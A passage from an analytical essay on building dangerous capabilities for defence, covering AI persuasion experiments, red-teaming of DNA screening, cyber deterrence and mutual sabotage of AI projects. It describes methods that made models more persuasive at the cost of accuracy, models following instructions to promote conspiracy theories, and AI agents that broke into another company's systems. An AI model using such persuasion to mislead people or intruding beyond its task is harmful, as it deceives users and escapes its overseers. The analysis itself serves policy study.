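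Nobody has measured how much harm any of these limits has prevented. On current evidence, the premise about added harm is most plausible for a laboratory that protects its parameters well, tests in networks that really are isolated, and gives many kinds of defenders access before they are attacked. It is much less plausible for a developer that publishes a complete attack tool, because the developer cannot withdraw the tool and its users include people who would otherwise lack the skill to attack.

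### A small test that led to a repair

One test in biology took on much less risk. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of sequences from known toxins and dangerous viruses. AI tools for designing proteins can rewrite a toxin's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function, so an order might no longer resemble anything on those lists.

In a 2025 *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues tested four screening programs. They used open-source design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the sequences through the programs, which did not detect them reliably. The team worked confidentially with the programs' makers on fixes before publishing. After the fixes, the programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants that seemed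 most likely to work.

The researchers did this work on computers and made none of the proteins, so they don't know how many of the variants would have been toxic. They also restricted access to the sensitive data. An independent organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds it and reviews requests from researchers. This lets other scientists check the work without making public the sequences that had escaped detection.

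This supports attacking a defence on a small scale to find out where it fails. It supports building a stronger attacker much less, because the team used design tools that anyone could already download. The repair was also unusually easy to distribute because many DNA companies use the same few screening programs, whereas a software fix may have to reach millions of computers. After the repair, about 3 percent of the most worrying variants still got through, and the fixes don't help with DNA companies that don't screen their orders.

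## Persuasive AI as a means of defence

Much the same argument can be made for AI that is good at changing people's minds. Foreign governments and scammers will use it, so defenders need it too. Defenders could use it to talk people out of conspiracy theories, answer foreign propaganda, or persuade families to leave their homes before a flood. Researchers also want persuasive models so they can measure the danger and guard against it.

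### Informing, persuading and manipulating

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. This definition would include a timetable that corrects a traveller's belief about when the train leaves. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which a persuader wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, whereas someone who informs wants the listener to have the relevant facts, whatever they conclude. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them.

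Suppose a river is rising. A forecaster who says it will reach the town by midnight is informing people. An official who argues that they should leave because of the forecast is persuading them. An official who falsely tells them that all their neighbours have gone is manipulating them, even if leaving is the right thing to do.

It is hard for an AI to inform people without also persuading them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. They instructed some versions of the AI to take a side, but the one version without such instructions still made people's opinions more favourable to feminism. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging such influence by comparing the changes an AI causes with those in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss a policy at length before giving their views.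 If both move people in the same direction, the AI's influence is easier to defend. But the comparison could miss an AI that did this by lying.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

The best-known defensive use is described in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

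In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that a coding error had added stray rows to the paper's public dataset and that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described. The main finding still looks sound. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20 percent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments.

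The need to counter conspiracy theories is not rare, since they are always circulating. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary accurate communication would be enough in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 people just after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 1,042 just after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All suspected a conspiracy. Some talked with an AI instructed to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted with an AI about another subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point.

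A fact sheet is therefore a poor substitute, at least in its effect on the same day. But the AI may not have needed any special skill at persuasion. Unlike a fact sheet, it could answer each person's own reasons. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the success of such conversations mainly to their factual content. Patient human experts might do as well, if there were enough of them.

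The lasting benefit is also uncertain. Two months later, people who had the debunking conversation about the attempt on Trump were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on whether people suspected a conspiracy behind an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

Experiments on politics give little reason to expect AI to persuade people only of the truth, so using it for defence carries risks. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with an AI that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The think tank AEI reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland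 produced shifts of about 10 points. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. The researchers had told the AI to stick to facts, yet in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it promoted candidates on the right.

The largest study examined what makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased the shift in opinion by less than one percentage point. The number of checkable claims the AI made mattered more. An AI told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one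 told only to be as persuasive as it could.

The team also tried two kinds of training for persuasiveness. In one, models learned to imitate conversations that had persuaded people. This made their claims more accurate but no more persuasive. In the other, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the AI sent that one. On open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other changes reduced accuracy more. When GPT-4o was told to argue with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by about 16 points, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average conversation.

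Training for persuasiveness can lower accuracy, but the false claims may not be making the model more persuasive. When the team told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims and was no more convincing. The errors seem more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, a developer could in principle remove the errors and keep the persuasive effect, though this would be hard with dozens of claims per conversation.

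*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, also points to the volume of claims as a source of AI's persuasiveness. The study compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell when the AI was wrong, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had lied.

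Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether defenders can have the useful version without the harmful one. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. Changes in belief are in points on a 100-point scale:

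| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about equally good at spreading conspiracy theories and at correcting them. That is about as bad as a capability can be by the test of symmetry, because misuse takes no more skill than protection. With the instruction, the AI lost almost two thirds of its power to mislead and kept nearly all of its power to correct. This is the best evidence that a mostly defensive version is possible. It also weakens the case for training models to be more persuasive, since an ordinary model that sticks to the truth already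 provides most of the defensive benefit.

The remaining 4.6 points are still a concern, however, because an AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The restriction is also only a sentence in the model's instructions, and whoever writes the instructions can delete it. A developer can build a sturdier safeguard into the model itself. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed instructions to promote them.

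Such safeguards do not restrict people who train their own models. In the 2025 study, choosing the most persuasive reply raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. An organisation with modest resources could do the same.

### Answering foreign influence campaigns

Several governments, or companies close to them, have shown interest in AI for covert influence. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about an AI system for tracking public opinion and producing tailored propaganda. GoLaxy disputed their account. The same month, The Intercept reported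 that the US Special Operations Command was looking for AI to influence foreign audiences. Most of the early campaigns produced posts and comments, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

Interest in persuasive AI doesn't show that it works, and the evidence from outside the laboratory is much less alarming. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation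 in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, but a foreign government can't force people to have such a conversation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. That is harder to establish, because a successful covert campaign would try to leave no trace. Still, the premise that the threat is grave looks weaker for persuasion than for hacking, whose victims can measure their losses.

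Foreign propaganda often needs an answer, especially around elections, but there are safer ways to answer much of it than for a government to run its own persuasive AI. Governments can expose a campaign, platforms can remove its accounts, and journalists can correct its claims. People can also learn to resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gave some protection. Covert counter-persuasion would probably achieve little if hostile persuasion achieves as little as Kalla found, and if hostile persuasion achieves a great deal, the defenders' version would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

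A campaign that a government sees as a response to an adversary can also hurt bystanders. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to spread doubts in the Philippines about China's Sinovac vaccine, partly in response to Chinese attempts to blame the United States for the virus. The campaign did not depend on AI. It put Filipinos who were deciding whether to get vaccinated at risk.

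### Urging people to act in an emergency

Persuading people to leave before a hurricane or a flood is the use most like stopping an asteroid, because the need is rare and lives depend on it. There is some evidence that AI can move people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI led more of them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The effect had disappeared about four and a half months later, but this would not matter in an evacuation, where people only have to act once.

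None of these experiments involved an evacuation, and signing a petition is much easier than leaving home. The petition study also found no correlation between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. An AI that is good at convincing people a storm is dangerous might therefore be no good at getting them to leave.

Ordinary communication would probably provide most of the benefit. Many people who stay behind in an evacuation already know about the danger but have no car, or have a relative they can't move. They need transport and answers to practical questions, and an AI that only informs could help answer the questions. Persuasion might save the life of someone who has heard the warning and has a way out but still refuses to go. Honest persuasion would be easier to justify than a lie, which could also make people ignore the next warning.

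Even then, an emergency agency would have little reason to build a persuasive model in advance. It could write instructions for a general model in a day, whereas nobody could build a nuclear device and a rocket that fast. Finding out whether the instructions work and agreeing who may use them would take longer, but neither requires a model trained to persuade.

### Measuring the danger

Researchers can only learn how persuasive a model is by letting it try to persuade someone, so ordinary communication can't replace these tests. Each new model has to be tested again. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical design. Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argued against participants' views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants, while a comparison group watched an unrelated video.

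Tests like this carry little risk, because they involve volunteers and last a few minutes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also corrected the AI's false claims with each participant before they left. Training a model to be as persuasive as possible is harder to justify. The 2025 study showed that a small open-weight model can become as persuasive as a much larger one, which regulators needed to know, but it also described a method that propagandists could copy.

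### How laboratories treat the risk

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in late 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced a revised version that no longer tracked persuasion. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI explained that it already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views and built in safeguards to back this up.

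Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He noted that persuasion was not even on the new list of risks for further research, and said that including it had been a strength of the original framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its other rules.

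Kalla's field experiment gives OpenAI's decision some support, since harm that builds up slowly and faintly fits the five tests poorly. GPT-5.2's refusals also show that OpenAI kept safeguards after dropping the category. But a rule about how customers may use a model does not measure how persuasive the model is. A company that relies on such rules could miss a sudden jump in ability, and would then depend on outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on several of the large experiments. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework tracks.

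### How persuasion differs from hacking

A software company can send one patch to millions of computers, but the nearest equivalent for people who have been persuaded is a correction. Corrections worked very well in the first of the conspiracy experiments. After the AI's false claims were rebutted in a second conversation, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers knew whom the AI had misled and what it had told them, and they still had those people's attention. A government responding to a covert campaign would usually have none of these advantages.

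Persuasion wears off by itself. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The harm is therefore less lasting than that from stolen secrets, though a vote or a riot may happen before the effect fades.

Success is also hard to verify. A defender can test a software repair by rerunning the attack, but has to rely on surveys to judge whether a persuasion campaign worked, and what people say in a survey may not predict what they do. A more basic problem is that nobody has the standing to say what a citizen is supposed to believe about immigration or taxes, in the way that a computer's owner can say what the computer is supposed to do.

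This matters most when a government uses persuasive AI on its own citizens, because they are meant to judge it. Even debunking can be dangerous. A fact-check of the theories that participants named in the 2026 conspiracy experiments rated 91 percent of them false and 2 percent true. An official AI that argued against every suspicion would usually be right, but it would also argue against the true theories, which are the ones a government would most want people to drop.

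An honest government's persuasive AI might also work badly on the people it most wanted to reach. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT, instructed not to deceive people, was less persuasive in correcting their misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Citizens who distrust the government would probably see an official AI as biased too. That would tempt officials to hide the government's role, which would itself deceive the people the AI talks to.

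## Whether dangerous capabilities deter attack

Some people argue that a dangerous capability can protect its owner even while unused, because potential attackers know it is there. By contrast, a nuclear device can protect people from an asteroid only if someone launches it, and an AI model finds software flaws only when someone runs it. If the argument about deterrence is right, even a capability that is almost never used could do good every day.

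### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), defines deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe it will cost them more than they gain. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. Roughly, an attack is worth making if

*pG* > *C* + *qL*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and *L* the loss from punishment. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and has a 50 percent chance of bringing in $100,000. With no risk of punishment, it makes an average profit of $40,000. Better defences that cut the chance of success to 5 percent would turn this into a loss of $5,000. So would leaving the defences alone and creating a 5 percent chance of a $900,000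 punishment.

Siebens and Pytlak (2025) explain in *Beyond Denial*, a Microsoft-funded report for the Stimson Center, that the threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the attacker believes the victim has the means and the will to retaliate. The attacker must also know roughly which acts would bring a response, and expect the victim to work out who was responsible.

Chemical weapons in the Second World War are one of the better examples of deterrence. Nye argues that fear of retaliation stopped Hitler from using them against Britain and the United States, while Japan used them against China. This supports holding a terrible weapon to prevent its use, though Nye also warns that it is always hard to show that deterrence is why someone held back.

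### Counting deterrence in the case for asteroid defence

Nobody can deter an asteroid, so any deterrent value of nuclear explosives kept for asteroids comes from their other use, which is destroying cities. A government that counts this value is arguing for national defence as well as planetary defence, and several of the six premises change.

Protection from asteroids benefits everyone, including the government's rivals, whereas a nuclear deterrent mainly benefits its owner and the owner's allies. People in other countries might accept some risk for protection from asteroids, but they have much less reason to accept it for another country's military strength. The safer alternatives also differ, with kinetic impactors for asteroid defense and conventional forces, alliances and diplomacy for deterrence.

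The two benefits also conflict. To reassure other countries, a government might store the parts of its devices separately, admit foreign inspectors or require several states to approve a launch, but each step makes the devices less useful as a threat. The government therefore can't claim both the full deterrent value of a weapon and the full safety of a device usable only against an asteroid. In any case, a state with thousands of warheads would gain almost no deterrence from another 20.

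Nuclear deterrence may be valuable, but nobody knows how valuable. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that people may give it too much credit for preventing nuclear war. Even President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy, who both managed the Cuban missile crisis, disagreed about how dangerous it was. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while Bundy later put it at no more than 1 in 100. Adding deterrence to the case for an asteroid reserve therefore brings in the uncertainty about war that kept Baum from reaching a firm conclusion.

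### Threatening to retaliate with cyberattacks

Cyber weapons are hard to use as a threat because revealing one can make it useless. If a government announces that it can shut down a rival's power grid, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. If the government says nothing, it keeps the weapon but deters nobody. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signalling paradox and cites the 2023 cyber strategy in which the US Defense Department conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect by themselves.

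A government can partly avoid the problem by showing general skill without revealing a particular exploit. Nye wonders whether Russia and China meant Americans to find the malicious software they had reportedly placed in the US power grid. AI might also help, because a state that could produce new exploits quickly could replace any it revealed. Bahrami and colleagues, four of whom work for companies that sell security products, expect AI to remove the human limits on how fast states can prepare and repeat attacks. This is plausible, but the target could use similar models to find and repair its flaws.

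The effects of a cyberattack are also uncertain to both sides, which makes the threat of one less frightening. The target may have changed its network since the attacker last looked, or may recover quickly. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start of its 2022 invasion, but Bahrami and colleagues report that the damage was limited and Ukraine soon recovered. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but it only delayed Iran's enrichment of uranium.

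Identifying the attacker often takes months. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government had trouble convincing outside experts that North Korea was responsible without exposing its sources. Still, Nye thinks some deterrence is possible, because attackers can never be sure they have hidden well enough.

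AI agents may also attack without anyone intending it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fear of punishment might make a laboratory more careful with its tests, but it may have no effect on the agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

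Governments can answer a cyberattack with sanctions, criminal charges or, in extreme cases, military force instead of a cyberattack of their own. Siebens and Pytlak argue that effective deterrence depends more on political resolve than on technology. They want governments to say clearly what they will punish and to agree on standards of evidence. One obstacle is that governments spy on each other and don't want to face harsh penalties for it. AI that can attack would do little to remove that obstacle, so retaliation is a weak reason to build it.

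Denial avoids most of these problems. A secure network deters attackers whoever they are, and its owner doesn't have to threaten anyone. Nye thinks good defences can stop most attacks by unskilled people, though not those by the best military and intelligence agencies. Siebens and Pytlak are less optimistic about denial because attacks have continued to grow despite heavy spending on defence. AI that can carry out attacks contributes to denial when it helps defenders find and fix flaws. But this is largely the same benefit as preventing break-ins, so a laboratory shouldn't count it twice.

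### Disrupting attackers in advance

*Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2023) argues that denial should rely on operations against attackers' cyber forces rather than simply on better defences. This is close to the American doctrine of "persistent engagement", under which cyber forces confront adversaries continuously instead of waiting for a major attack. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* explains that the doctrine aims to disrupt attacks and to raise attackers' costs.

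The case for disrupting attacks before they start is fairly strong in principle. Attackers have to rent servers, write or buy software and find a way into each target. A defender who is already inside the attackers' network can watch these preparations, warn the targets and disable the servers. One operation might protect thousands of organisations, including hospitals and schools that are slow to install fixes. Disruption also avoids the signalling paradox, because the defender can use the capability without announcing it first.

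Some cyber operations have succeeded. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread political messages under false identities. In 2016 American forces attacked the Islamic State's online operations. Bahrami and colleagues count this attack among the cyber operations that had an effect, but note that the United States was far stronger than its target and that the attack wasn't closely tied to the daily fighting.

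The effects may not last. In autumn 2020 Cyber Command reportedly interfered with Trickbot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware. Microsoft obtained a court order against the same network and said it had disabled 94 percent of the network's most important servers. The operators rebuilt it and carried on until early 2022. Even a few weeks' disruption can be valuable just before an election, but Microsoft's part did not require breaking into anyone's computers.

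The overall record is hard to interpret. Siebens and Pytlak observe that lesser cyberattacks are constant but the most severe are fairly rare, which may mean that states fear the consequences of severe attacks. Governments keep most of their operations secret, so outsiders can't count the attacks those operations prevented. The evidence is stronger for occasionally disrupting a known group before a known event than for running a permanent campaign. Both require the ability to break into other people's systems, the cyber capability that ordinary defenders have the least reason to use.

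### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might dominate every other, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it, and propose turning this expectation into a stable arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could begin with secret interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks or the bombing of data centres.

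The proposal is therefore another argument for holding a dangerous capability that its owner hopes never to use. It relies mainly on denial, since sabotage is meant to make a bid for dominance fail. This makes two of the problems with cyber retaliation less important. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state can disrupt a rival's project without waiting for an attack or identifying an attacker. The rival may also be deterred without knowing who would carry out the sabotage.

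Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* splits the prediction into three claims. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States is ahead and China is making the threats. The probabilities are Delaney's own judgements, and each is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
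| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by six months or more. The estimate does not cover whether the resulting arrangement would last for years.

The argument that a rival would expect to be dominated depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the leader's advantage may stay small, that a rival could steal its models, and that nuclear weapons might still deter a state with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems carried out AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. A rival could fear this without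 being certain of it, but it would need to be fairly confident before risking a war.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that it is harder for states to reliably monitor rivals' AI projects than the deterrence proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, and that most laboratories have weak security against spies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections.

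*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that using the threat of attack to obtain inspections is circular, because the threat isn't credible if the state needs those inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line. The state could threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail. The objection seems strong for activity inside a data centre, but weaker for the data centre itself, which satellites can see.

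Hendrycks and Khoja say that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear reason for sabotage. Their critics reply that laboratories automate research a little at a time, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. MIRI adds that the final stage might be too quick for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this stage would last months to years under most projections, and that vague limits can still deter. They cite the US power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond.

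The example is not very convincing, because other states may have had little wish to attack the grid in peacetime. Siebens and Pytlak think vague limits encourage states to probe until they meet a serious response. Such probing might be tolerable with minor cyberattacks, but it would be much more dangerous if the serious response were a missile strike on a data centre.

**Would sabotage work?** Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an act of sabotage they can go back to a copy made before the damage. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Developers could also protect their computers by spreading them across many sites or putting them underground. In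 *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a determined state, but they think delay is still useful. Protecting a project would take money and time away from research, and a state that did so anyway would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the more modest claim that delay is useful, but a threat that only slows a project may not deter a government that believes the winner will rule the world.

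A government whose data centres come under attack might retaliate, which could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a series of small escalating steps, so that each state has a chance to back down. They argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

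Some governments would probably consider sabotage anyway. But preparing for it could add to the danger, especially if each side kept intruders in the other's networks and had to interpret quickly what it saw there. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks, the threat of sabotage would depend entirely on missiles, with no smaller steps to take first.

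Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate, whereas under MAIM, safety depends on each side being ready to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while gathering better intelligence and making their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry better able to survive attacks and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

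These alternatives seem safer if AI's military advantages arrive gradually, as Mazarr expects. They are less reassuring if one country gets far ahead in a few months, because resilience might not protect the other and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. They also conflict with MAIM over security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. Delaney therefore lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity as a possible policy for people who favour MAIM. But weak security would also help anyone trying to steal a model capable of attacks.

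### The security dilemma

Better protection for a data centre may threaten a rival, who loses the ability to stop what happens inside, even if the owner sees it as harmless. This is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive preparations make the other feel less safe. The other side then prepares too, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack.

The problem is severe in cyberspace because the same intrusion can serve several purposes. A government might enter a rival's network to learn about planned attacks, but Nye notes that the rival may not be able to tell this spying from preparations for sabotage. Siebens and Pytlak call this the "cyber security dilemma". It affects both persistent engagement and MAIM, since each relies on spying that looks like the first stage of an attack.

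In the simple version shown in the table, two states each decide whether to build a capability that could be used for attack. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to state A, and the second is its value to state B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states get their best result when neither builds. But if A holds back and B builds, A gets its worst result. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. Two peaceful states could therefore both build because each thought the other probably would.

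Visible limits can help by reducing the harm from misplaced trust. Suppose inspections would warn A early enough to start building before it fell far behind. The value of its worst result might rise from 1 to 1.75. A should then hold back if it thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to do the same.

Inspections are not enough if each state would most like to be the only one with the capability. If building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better by building, regardless of what B did, and the same would be true for B. A lasting lead in AI might be this valuable. The states would then also need a way to take the advantage away from a state that cheated, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of sabotage to back up any agreement.

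Limits work best on things that are large, slow to build and easy to count. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences so that each side stayed open to retaliation. Satellites could watch for the large radars and launch sites that a forbidden system would need. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Data centres and chip factories share some of these features. MIRI suggests limiting them long before anyone has a dangerous model, although this would also delay some of AI's benefits. Attack-capable software would be much harder to inspect, because inspectors can't count copies of a model from the air, and a model that writes ordinary programs may also write exploits. States can still promise not to use such models against hospitals or power stations, but a rival may be unable to check the promise until someone breaks it.

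## Telling a defensive purpose from a pretext

Inspectors who could count every warhead and every copy of an AI model still wouldn't know what the owners wanted them for. Most owners say they want them for defence, and many mean it. A pretext is a reason people give for something they are doing for another reason.

### Whether motive matters

None of the six premises is about motive. If a nuclear device is the only thing that can stop an asteroid, it works just as well when its builders cared only about winning the contract. On this view, people should examine the argument and ignore who is making it.

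That would be enough if outsiders could check the premises, but often they can't. The Center for Public Integrity's *A new use for nuclear weapons* (2013) quotes David Dearborn, the Livermore weapons designer whose team simulated explosions near rubble piles. He said that only the nuclear laboratories have the information needed to understand accurately the push from such an explosion. He may well be right, but then the public has to trust institutions that would benefit from a particular answer. Motive also helps predict what an owner will do later. Someone who only wants to stop asteroids should give up the device once telescopes have ruled out the threat, while someone who wants it for war will look for another reason to keep it.

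Asking whether the defensive reason changed the decision is more useful than requiring it to be the only motive. Most owners have several motives, so that requirement would rule out almost every programme. For example, if a government says it keeps warheads for defence against asteroids, the test is whether it would dismantle them if there were no asteroids. If it would keep them anyway, asteroids are not its real reason, even if its officials sincerely worry about them.

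### The retained warhead parts

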